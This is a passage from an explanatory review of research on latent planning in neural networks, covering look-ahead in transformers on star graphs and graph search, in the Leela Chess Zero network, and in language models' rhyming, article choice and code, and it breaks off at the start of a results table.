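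This would explain why Saparov and colleagues succeeded with star graphs, since their stars had arms of many lengths. It probably also explains why Brinkmann and colleagues succeeded, though their transformer was also trained with correct prefixes. In a tree with many forks, the model must also make choices at later nodes, and those choices get easier as the path approaches the goal.

Frydenlund also questions whether the star tests planning. In one experiment, the model first had to pair the beginning of each arm with its end. It could identify the beginnings and ends but mostly could not match them, although this only involves following edges. It learned to solve the star in 4 of 80 trials. This suggests that tracing an arm is hard and choosing one is easy. But look-ahead requires tracing several edges without writing them down, so the result changes the explanation for the models' failure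 more than it supports the view that they can plan. None of Frydenlund's fixes worked well on larger stars.

Another remedy is to make the model predict further ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict several tokens from the same position, a method that DeepSeek-V3's developers also used for their language model. On star graphs with two arms, accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary training, however much data they added. Predicting one extra token raised it to 100% with half a million examples. The extra token comes after a node that the model hasn't yet seen, so the model can't find it by copying along one edge.

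In a simplified two-layer transformer, this extra prediction teaches the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then find the node before it, so the transformer again works backwards. Predicting several tokens also helped on trees that fork at every step, where the copying cheat doesn't work. Ordinary training made progress on these trees, but predicting several tokens was still better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which every variable must be set so that all the clauses hold, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the transformer learned to predict seven tokens at a time.

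### Searching in writing with look-ahead inside

A transformer can spread its search over several forward passes by writing down each node it visits, including wrong turns, and using this record to decide where to go next. In depth-first search, it follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then backs up to the most recent node with an unexplored branch.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that two layers are enough to search a graph efficiently. The first layer copies each token's predecessor, so that each edge and each written move can be read from a single position. The second layer has two heads. One raises the score of every node that the current node leads to, but cancels the increase for nodes already visited. The other gives a smaller increase to the node from which the search first reached the current node. The transformer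 therefore backtracks only when the current node leads to no unvisited nodes.

They also prove a lower bound on the size of a single-layer transformer, where size is the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision. For a graph with *N* nodes, a single layer needs a size that grows at least as fast as *N*<sup>2</sup>, while *N* log *N* is sufficient with two layers. This doesn't rule out a wide enough single layer, but it would quickly become impractical as *N* grows.

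More layers let the transformer look ahead before each written move. Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with *k* layers, for any *k* of at least three, that checks whether the goal is within

*L* = 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup>

steps of the current node by way of an unvisited neighbour. If it is, the transformer goes to such a neighbour, and otherwise it continues its ordinary depth-first search.

| Layers | Steps of look-ahead |
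|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 17 |

The radius around each neighbour, 2<sup>*k*−3</sup>, doubles with each added layer because, as in path merging, each layer joins sets of reachable nodes. On a star with eight edges per arm, a six-layer model would find the right arm at once. A five-layer model might first have to follow a wrong arm to its end, writing down every node on the way there and back.

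The deeper transformers have weights chosen by hand. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can produce the two-layer search, but only when the first layer is fixed in advance and every training example is a relabelled copy of one carefully chosen graph and route. They do not show that training would produce the doubling.

Saparov and colleagues had already trained transformers on depth-first search, using inputs that included a record of the nodes visited so far. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, which fits the theory that a small fixed depth suffices. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Larger transformers needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that they had no overall advantage.

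## What does a chess network show about look-ahead in a richer task?

The neural network inside Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, uses information about its own later moves to choose its current move, at least in hard tactical puzzles. In thousands of puzzles, though, the network plays a different move from the winning one, even when this look-ahead is active and a middle layer ranks the winning move first.

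### A network built to win

Researchers built the maze and graph transformers to study them, whereas the Leela team built its network to win games. A short algorithm can solve each of the maze and graph tasks, but no short algorithm plays good chess in one forward pass, because the possible continuations multiply too quickly. Strong players calculate some lines and otherwise rely on judgements about factors such as material and king safety. Chess is therefore closer than a maze to the tasks language models face, though its rules are exact and people know what looking ahead involves.

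The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers. They count 109 million parameters, while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives about 95 million for the same network. The network is a transformer that uses each of the 64 squares as a token. It scores each possible move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. This suggests where to look for information about future moves.

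In competition, Leela runs a tree search that explores many lines of play and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. These studies use the network without search, taking the move it ranks highest in a single forward pass. A bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above those of most amateurs.

The search did shape the network's training, however. An earlier Leela network played games against itself, with a search before every move. If the search visited move *a* a total of *N*(*a*) times, the training target for that move was

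*π*(*a*) = *N*(*a*) / Σ<sub>b</sub> *N*(*b*),

where the sum runs over all legal moves. The network thus learned to predict in one pass what a search had found by evaluating many positions. Nobody told it how to do this, and it could have relied on recognizing patterns. Still, its training gave it an unusually direct reason to look ahead, which the Sokoban agents' reward did not.

### Finding the follow-up move

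In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook's move to h4 before it moves the knight.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met three conditions. A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, had to give each of the player's moves a probability of no more than 10%. Leela had to give each of them at least 50%. The opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious, so that there was only one follow-up to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

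Filtering the puzzles this way is a sensible way to find look-ahead if it exists, but it restricts the claim to difficult tactical positions that Leela solves. The filtering also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, up from 47% before filtering. The effects described below are generally much weaker in the other 17%.

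For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as moving one piece, that spoiled the winning move for Leela but hardly affected the weak network's output. They then copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is its probability. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the follow-up reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Two other squares matter for obvious reasons: the one that differs between the boards and the one where the immediate move lands. Among the remaining 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

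The follow-up's square matters most in the middle layers, and the immediate move's square matters most near the end. One attention head in layer 12 helps move information from the first square to the second. In the example, it would carry information from h4 back to g6. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

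Other heads attend from a square to the squares a knight, bishop or rook could reach from it. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from attending to the follow-up's landing square. In the example, this would hide what a rook on h4 attacks. The puzzles tested all had lines that continued beyond the follow-up, and in 60% of them the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect.

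A probe given the immediate move's landing square identified the follow-up move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights.

In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes Leela play worse, but so do random changes. Researchers have made the Sokoban agents choose a particular different move by adding a direction, but Jenner's team had no such results for Leela. He said the other interventions had large but inconsistent effects, with no effect on some puzzles.

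### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined later moves in the same network and reports that it processes information up to seven moves ahead. Both chess studies count each player's turn as a move and the current turn as the first, so the seventh move is the player's third turn after the current one. The probe's accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still better than on a random network.

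The results depended heavily on the kind of position. A future move mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. It mattered least when the player's next move landed on the same square as the opponent's reply. This pattern held both early and late in a line, which suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances ahead. The layer 12 head that carries information backwards was especially important in lines that end in checkmate. Another head in that layer mattered more in longer lines without checkmate.

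Leela seems to have several specialized mechanisms for looking ahead. Cruz concedes that they might amount to sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn, for example, that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach h4, without working through the moves in order. It would still meet the definition of look-ahead, because it would be using information about a future move. Pattern matching and working through the moves should differ in how well they transfer to unfamiliar positions, so Cruz suggests testing positions unlike those in the training data, or chess with slightly different rules.

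Search also requires considering alternatives. To look for evidence of this, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela gave a probability of around one half each. Patching the follow-up's landing square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if the score of each first move depends on where it leads. Jenner told Filan about a similar, unpublished test on a few puzzles with two ways to start a checkmating sequence. Leela still evaluated the position as winning when the researchers interfered with one of them, but not when they interfered with both.

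Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network called BT4. They approximated its layers with sparse features, much as Spies and colleagues did for maze solvers, and found the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The overlap between the two sets, *A* and *B*, is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

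the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct ones. It averaged 7%, which means that the two moves had roughly 13 of their 100 features in common. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was under 2%.

BT4 therefore processes its leading candidate moves largely in parallel. But a network that scored each move without looking ahead could do the same, particularly since each move's score comes from the squares it starts and ends on. Cruz's experiment is better evidence that Leela compares lines of play, though it covers only positions where two moves are almost equally good. The network has at least two candidates available, and the moves that would follow them affect which one it chooses, but nobody has yet identified the steps that generate and evaluate them.

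### Winning moves that disappear

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so they could not have found cases in which look-ahead points to one move and the network plays another. Sandmann and colleagues looked for such cases using a version of the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at a given layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps between them, and passed the result to the part of the network that selects moves.

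They first had these truncated networks play one another. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, strength rose from 351 before the first layer to 993 after the sixth. It then rose slowly to 1,117, and the last three layers raised it to 2,268. The last layer alone added about 600 points, a gap at which the stronger player should score around 97% of the points.

Sandmann and colleagues then applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to the Lichess puzzles. The full network solved 23,601 of the puzzles that passed. In another 8,648, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the winning move ranked first after some earlier layer but not after the last one. In one close case, Black can sacrifice the queen on b1 and deliver checkmate with a rook on the next move. The sacrifice had a probability of 57% just before the last layer and 36.0% after it. A quiet pawn move rose from 9% to 36.1%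 and became the network's choice.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that the network still looked ahead. The follow-up's landing square was again unusually important in the middle layers. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could identify the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could use for patching.

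It is harder to show that the network ranked the winning move first because of look-ahead. Over three quarters of the solutions begin with a check, and a similar share with a capture, so a network that simply preferred forceful moves could sometimes find them. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move still ranked first before the last layer. When they cut the connection in layer 12, the move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in the next layer as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because the information can also travel by other routes. They show that look-ahead was necessary in many of the puzzles, but not in all of them.

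The evidence also doesn't show that the network recognizes forgotten puzzles as winning positions. A separate output that predicts the game's result gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6% in these puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. Once the researchers had made the winning move on the board, the figure for forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%. This output uses the same final activations as the choice of move, so both may lose the information at the same point. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so only the final feed-forward step could have displaced it.

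### Steering against caution

The network's mistakes have something in common. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they borrowed formulas for concepts such as king safety and threats from an older version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. For a concept *c*, they calculated the average change that a layer's preferred moves would bring about,

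Δ*c* = Σ<sub>m</sub> *P*(*m*) · (*c*<sub>after m</sub> − *c*<sub>before</sub>),

where *P*(*m*) is the probability the layer gives to move *m*. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the last few layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that most increases the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats. Just before the last layer, they shifted the activations in the opposite direction by half their average length. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

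In the general set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover solutions already found in some layer. Puzzles reward bold moves, so any push towards boldness should help somewhat. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their concepts were merely stand-ins for captures, checks and sacrifices. This explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than it would predict. Steering in random directions did much worse. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, though the researchers have not identified the mechanism.

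Lin and colleagues found a similar mistake in BT4 by a different method. In a position where White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Switching off a feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%, almost the same result as removing the pawn from the board. They conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence. But this is a single position, and the intermediate steps they propose each shifted the probabilities by less than four percentage points when tested.

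Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them, so the training target was not at fault. These positions were probably absent from the network's training data. A preference for safety helps in most games, and the network seems to have generalized it to rare positions where it leads to the wrong move.

### When does a plan decide the move?

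Finding a planning mechanism that affects a network's output does not show that the mechanism determines the output. In Leela, it competes with other influences. The results on the general set imply that roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, or about two in five of the network's failures.

Leela was trained only on chess, so this kind of conflict does not require broad training, but it seems to require a task in which several methods are useful. The tree-climbing transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues had little opportunity for conflict on short paths, and the Sokoban network's plan for its boxes strongly influences its moves.

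But the Sokoban studies trained their probes to predict what the agent would actually do, so the probes weren't trained to detect plans that the agent makes and then abandons. Comparing the move each layer would choose with the network's final move, as Sandmann and colleagues did for Leela, might reveal such plans. They found forgotten puzzles in all six Leela networks they checked, though they tested the causes in only one.

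Leela's search usually corrects the mistake during a game. When limited to searching eight positions, the full engine solved 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 it solved 99.1%. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a model without such a search has nothing to correct an override before it reaches the output.

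## What planning has been found inside language models?

Some language models settle on a word before they write the words that lead up to it. In the clearest case, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before it began the line. Smaller open models do something similar over two or three words, for example writing "an" because "accountant" is coming, but they mostly choose their rhymes near the end of the line. In each case the plan is a target to write towards. None of the studies below shows a model comparing several continuations by where they would lead.

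### A rhyme chosen before the line

The last word of a rhyming line has to rhyme and make sense. A model could write the line word by word and look for a suitable word at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, to use the first method. They asked it to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

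To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million sparse features, many of which respond to a single recognizable concept. The substitute shows which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because it only approximates the model, they then tested the influences it showed by changing the same features in the model itself.

The important features were active on the newline, the token between the two lines. The end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. Steering at any other token did not change the ending.

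The target also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted other features active before comparisons, which helps explain why the model wrote "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model instead wrote a transition that suited "habit". This meets both conditions for latent planning, since the target affects both what the model writes at the end and the words leading up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues then injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, the model normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line about "the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include near misses.

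The model wrote a fluent line ending in the injected word "green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". This shows how strongly the target word controls the line. It also suggests that no later step checks whether the target rhymes, although a strong injection might overwhelm such a check.

The 70% measures how often the model follows a target researchers planted, and it is less clear how often the model sets one for itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their substitute model may lack the right features for the other half, or the original model may not have planned those lines. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their published cases as existence proofs from a biased sample. Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders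 can't reproduce the result because the model is proprietary. The model is also two years old, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Researchers can study open models more freely because anyone can download the weights. Hanna and Ameisen examined five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using sparse features much like those in the Haiku study. Their main task, the one with the accountant, used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an".

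All five models were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a", which is much more common than "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the other two scored in between.

In the largest model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", and they activate other features that promote "an". To test whether the choice of article depends on such planning features, the researchers switched them off in examples the models had got right and multiplied them by five in examples they had got wrong. Removing the features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help.

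Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". This makes sense if the models write "a" by default and need the plan only to write "an". Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they already have a connection from the upcoming noun to the article. Far fewer of their planning features are active on the "an" examples they get wrong than on those they get right, which suggests that they often fail to form the plan.

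The "accountant" features might instead raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding all other features fixed, so that boosting the "accountant" features could affect "an" only directly. Boosting then hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through the intermediate features that promote an article.

The small models' failures probably don't come from not knowing the answers. In the task about the remaining dogs, where the model has to write "is" before "1", small models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but did not use the result in time to choose the right verb.

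The same models did much worse with Spanish articles. When they had to choose between "el" and "la", none of them got "la" right more than about 60% of the time. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. The Qwen models may be weak in Spanish. They are better in Chinese, where nouns take measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test with ten Chinese sentences, swapping the planning features of one sentence for those of another produced the intended measure word in up to 52% of cases, and the swaps generally worked better in larger models.

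### Rhymes that arrive late

An article comes just before its noun, so these plans are very short. To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets. A larger Qwen model had written the lines, so the models were unlikely to have memorized them. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme, or about 80% if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme.

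Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", this model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The researchers found little planning at the start of the second line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. They caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and copy features for the sound "-ayed", which eventually led to "laid". When the researchers boosted these line-end features too early, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they suppressed the features, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly.

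The rhyme features at the end of the first line were the most likely place for a plan, so the researchers suppressed them and substituted the rhyme features of another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a substantial effect for models that often fail to rhyme even without interference, and it shows that the features influence a word several tokens later.

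It was harder to test whether the models had fitted the rest of the line to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen took the lines a model wrote with and without steering towards a new rhyme, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish both while steering it towards that rhyme. If the earlier words of the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when finishing that line. It did so about equally often for both lines. In the larger models, steering changed the earlier words more than random sampling did, but the new words suited the new rhyme no better than the old ones.

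This test isn't very sensitive, because the steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme regardless of the words in the line. The automatic rules for finding rhyme features also missed some. But the result is consistent with the circuit, in which the rhyme has little influence until the line is nearly over.

The models sometimes prepared a short phrase. In one couplet, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering ordinary story text with such features could produce whole phrases, such as "had a recurring dream" for the target "dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of attempts produced coherent text that included the target word and had its wording changed to suit it.

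Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have piecemeal planning abilities, with different circuits for different tasks. The circuits often have a similar shape, in which features for a coming word activate features for the words that should precede it. But a model has to learn to prepare for a noun separately from learning to prepare for a rhyme. It may learn the first, because articles are very common in its training text, and never learn the second. On this view, larger models plan more because they have room for more such circuits.

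### Where the rhyme is stored

Two other studies from 2026 tested couplets in many more models and looked for the tokens that carry information about the rhyme. The last word of the first line is an obvious candidate because it supplies the sound. The newline after it has no sound, so if changing the activations at the newline changes the rhyme, the model must already have moved some information about the rhyme there.

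Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. To change the rhyme, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines for each of two sounds and added a multiple of the difference at a single token:

*v* = 1.5 · (*a*<sub>new</sub> − *a*<sub>old</sub>),

where *a*<sub>new</sub> and *a*<sub>old</sub> are the two averages. At the last word, this worked in all the models, and in most of them it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. At the newline, it had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B (the numbers before the "B" give the parameters in billions).

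Ma and Rui compared 14 models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first token of the second line, and this advantage tended to grow with model size. On ordinary passages, by contrast, probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

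The researchers then replaced a token's activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. These are the results when they did so in every layer at once:

| Model | Rhyme changed by patching the last word | Rhyme changed by patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline. In its early layers, patching the last word changes the rhyme. Around layer 30, this stops working and patching the newline starts to work. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. Patching only the path through these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of attempts, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer.

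The patching results come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is very large, and Ma and Rui found the same pattern with steering vectors on a larger set. So in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, a probe can predict the coming rhyme at the newline, even though the model relies on information from elsewhere to produce it.

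Changing the rhyme at the end of the second line is weaker evidence of planning than Maar and colleagues take it to be. The intervention has much the same effect as changing how the first line ends, so a model that ignored the rhyme until the last word and then looked back at the first line would also switch to the new sound.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from another test. They removed the last word of the second line and asked the model to finish that line again without seeing the first. The model then has no line to rhyme with, so if the original rhyme sound returns unusually often, the other words in the second line must lead up to it. In all 23 models, the sound returned more often than chance would predict. In one example, steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain", where "sun and" clearly leads up to "rain".

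This seems to conflict with the finding that Qwen models do not fit their lines to the rhyme. Part of the explanation may be that a line can lead up to its rhyme even if only its last few words are chosen to suit it. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which usually mattered only towards the end of the line. That looks a lot like the late copying that Hanna and Ameisen describe, with an occasional prepared phrase. Building a whole line around its last word, as in the Haiku example, would be more impressive.

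The studies also seem to disagree about how large a model must be to plan. Maar and colleagues say that planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters, though weaker in small ones. Hanna and Ameisen find it reliable only at 14 billion, and then only on simple tasks. Different definitions of planning explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. When Maar and colleagues steered models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", the article shifted in the right direction in every model, whereas the smallest Qwen models in Hanna and Ameisen's study never wrote "an". The prompts may explain some of this difference, because Maar and colleagues always included one worked example with each article.

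Size alone does not determine whether a model uses the newline. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use it, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, apparently does. Something about the Gemma models' design or training probably matters too, but neither study identifies what.

Even the two Gemma models may form less specific plans than Haiku does. Maar and colleagues could easily steer them towards a rhyming sound but had much less success steering them towards particular words. When they tried to make the models choose between "night" and "light", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

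### Planning in code

A programmer often has to know how a line will continue before starting it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of planning in short Python programs written by Gemma 2 2B. They counted a feature as a plan if it promoted a later token and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token between the two, and removed the later token from the program.

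The study covered the first 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve. It classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, in which the features for a token matter only just before the model writes it. The other 36 were inconclusive. This can happen because the later token already appears in the prompt, or because suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

One task is to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" is already active when the model writes the comma after the name of the list. When the feature is suppressed, the model closes the bracket instead of writing the comma, so it never specifies what to sort by and fails the test. This is a good example of a token that depends on a later one, because the comma makes sense only if something follows it.

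Another example is less convincing. The program has to compute the *n*-th tetrahedral number, for which the model uses the formula

*n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) / 6.

When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for the "2", the model abandoned the formula and wrote a recursive function that gave wrong answers. But they trace the plan back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions, before the model has read what it is supposed to find. A language model's activations at a word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the feature at "find" can't be a plan for this formula, yet it met their criteria. Features at later words may well be part of a plan, but the criteria are evidently too easy to satisfy. They also note that some of the features that met the criteria promote one relevant token and nine that seem unrelated to the task.

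They also compared the model with its base version, which has had no instruction tuning. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model produced the right formula. They infer that instruction tuning helps a model choose among plans it can already form. This is plausible, but the sample is small, and the planned tasks may have been harder.

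Finally, they gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B the couplet about the carrot. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Haiku's line, but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Two models can therefore write equally good couplets when only one has planned the rhyme.

### When the future is predictable

A much broader claim comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained small probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict six properties of the coming response:

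- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining itself
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly.

The probes beat chance on all six, and they still worked on datasets they weren't trained on. In further tests with models of up to 72 billion parameters, the probes predicted response length and story animals better in the larger models of each family. They also predicted response length much better than the models' own estimates did.

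Under Dong and colleagues' definition of planning, a successful probe is enough to establish it. They acknowledge that they have not shown whether the activations influence the response. Hanna and Ameisen reject the definition and designed their experiment with story animals to test Dong and colleagues' study. In that experiment, swapping activations rarely produced the intended animal.

Their objection to the definition is sound. A model is more likely to get a hard question wrong, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict errors that the model never planned to make. Similarly, a request for an essay will get a longer response than a request for a date, so a probe that detects the type of request can predict length even if the model hasn't planned it. The new evidence from couplets also supports the objection, since Ma and Rui could read rhymes at positions where changing them had no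 effect.

The experiment itself is limited evidence because it covered only one of the six properties and one of the models that Dong and colleagues had studied. The multiple-choice answers are a more promising case. Maar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote explanations that justified it. In such cases, the answer probably came before the reasoning. To show this for the multiple-choice questions, researchers would have to change the predicted answer inside the model and see whether the explanation changes to match.

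### Writing towards a target

In the best-supported cases, the model holds a future word or sound and adjusts some of the words before it. The Sokoban network's plan contains more, since its arrows mark the steps as well as the destination. The plan Lindsey and colleagues found at the newline consists of possible last words. The model appears to work out the rest of the line as it writes, with the target word influencing its choices.

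A writer who knows only the last word of a line can still reach it, because there are many sensible ways to get to "rabbit" from almost any opening, and a clumsy phrase can still lead to a good ending. In Sokoban, however, a box may have only one workable route, so a player who knows only where the box should end up will often fail.

Search would also require a model to compare alternatives. Haiku had active features for both "rabbit" and "habit", and the base version of Gemma 2 2B had features for two different formulas, so a language model can hold more than one target at a time. But the model might settle on the stronger target without assessing where each one leads. In chess, Cruz found that interfering with the follow-up to one good move often made Leela prefer the other. Researchers could run a similar experiment with couplets by making it harder for the model to write a sensible line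 ending in "rabbit", without changing the features for the word itself, and checking whether it switches to "habit" before it starts the line.

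## Does latent planning get deeper as models grow?

Latent planning gets only a little deeper with model size on the one planning task that researchers have given to both tiny and very large models. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan three steps in a single forward pass, GPT-4o learned to plan five, and GPT-5.4 planned seven when its prompt contained examples. Tests of a different kind suggest that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can plan further ahead.

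### One puzzle for every size of model

*The Depth Ceiling*, by Yi Xu, Philipp Jettkant and Laura Ruis, makes this comparison using Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs, where the model has to choose the arm that leads from the centre to the target. Each star has *k* arms of *m* nodes, and *m* is the number of planning steps. The model answers with only the first node on the correct arm.

This design rules out the usual shortcuts. All the arms have the same length and shape, so nothing near the centre identifies the right first node. The model never sees any part of the correct path, so it can't follow the path by copying. Shallow rules of thumb can score respectably in Blocksworld, a stacking puzzle often used to test planning, but on a star they do no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues left out arms of two nodes because the answer would then be the node next to the target, which a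 model can find by matching a single edge.

A guess among the centre's neighbours is right 1/*k* of the time, so raw accuracy means different things for different stars. The researchers therefore converted it into a skill score,

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect record. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two arms, but 0.67 with ten.

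The tests used star graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms. A model passed at a given depth if, for at least one of these arm counts, guessing had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing as well. A model could still pass with little skill. With ten arms and 100 test graphs, 26 correct answers are enough, which is a skill of only 0.18. The reported depths are therefore the greatest at which a model showed any detectable skill, and it may become unreliable at much shallower depths.

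The researchers deliberately made the training unhelpful. They trained each copy of a model on stars of only one shape, gave feedback only on the final answer, and started again from the original weights for each greater depth. A model therefore could not learn three steps and then extend the method to four. It had to get all four right before training gave any sign of progress.

### Three steps, five steps, seven steps

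| Model | Preparation | Most steps |
|---|---|---|
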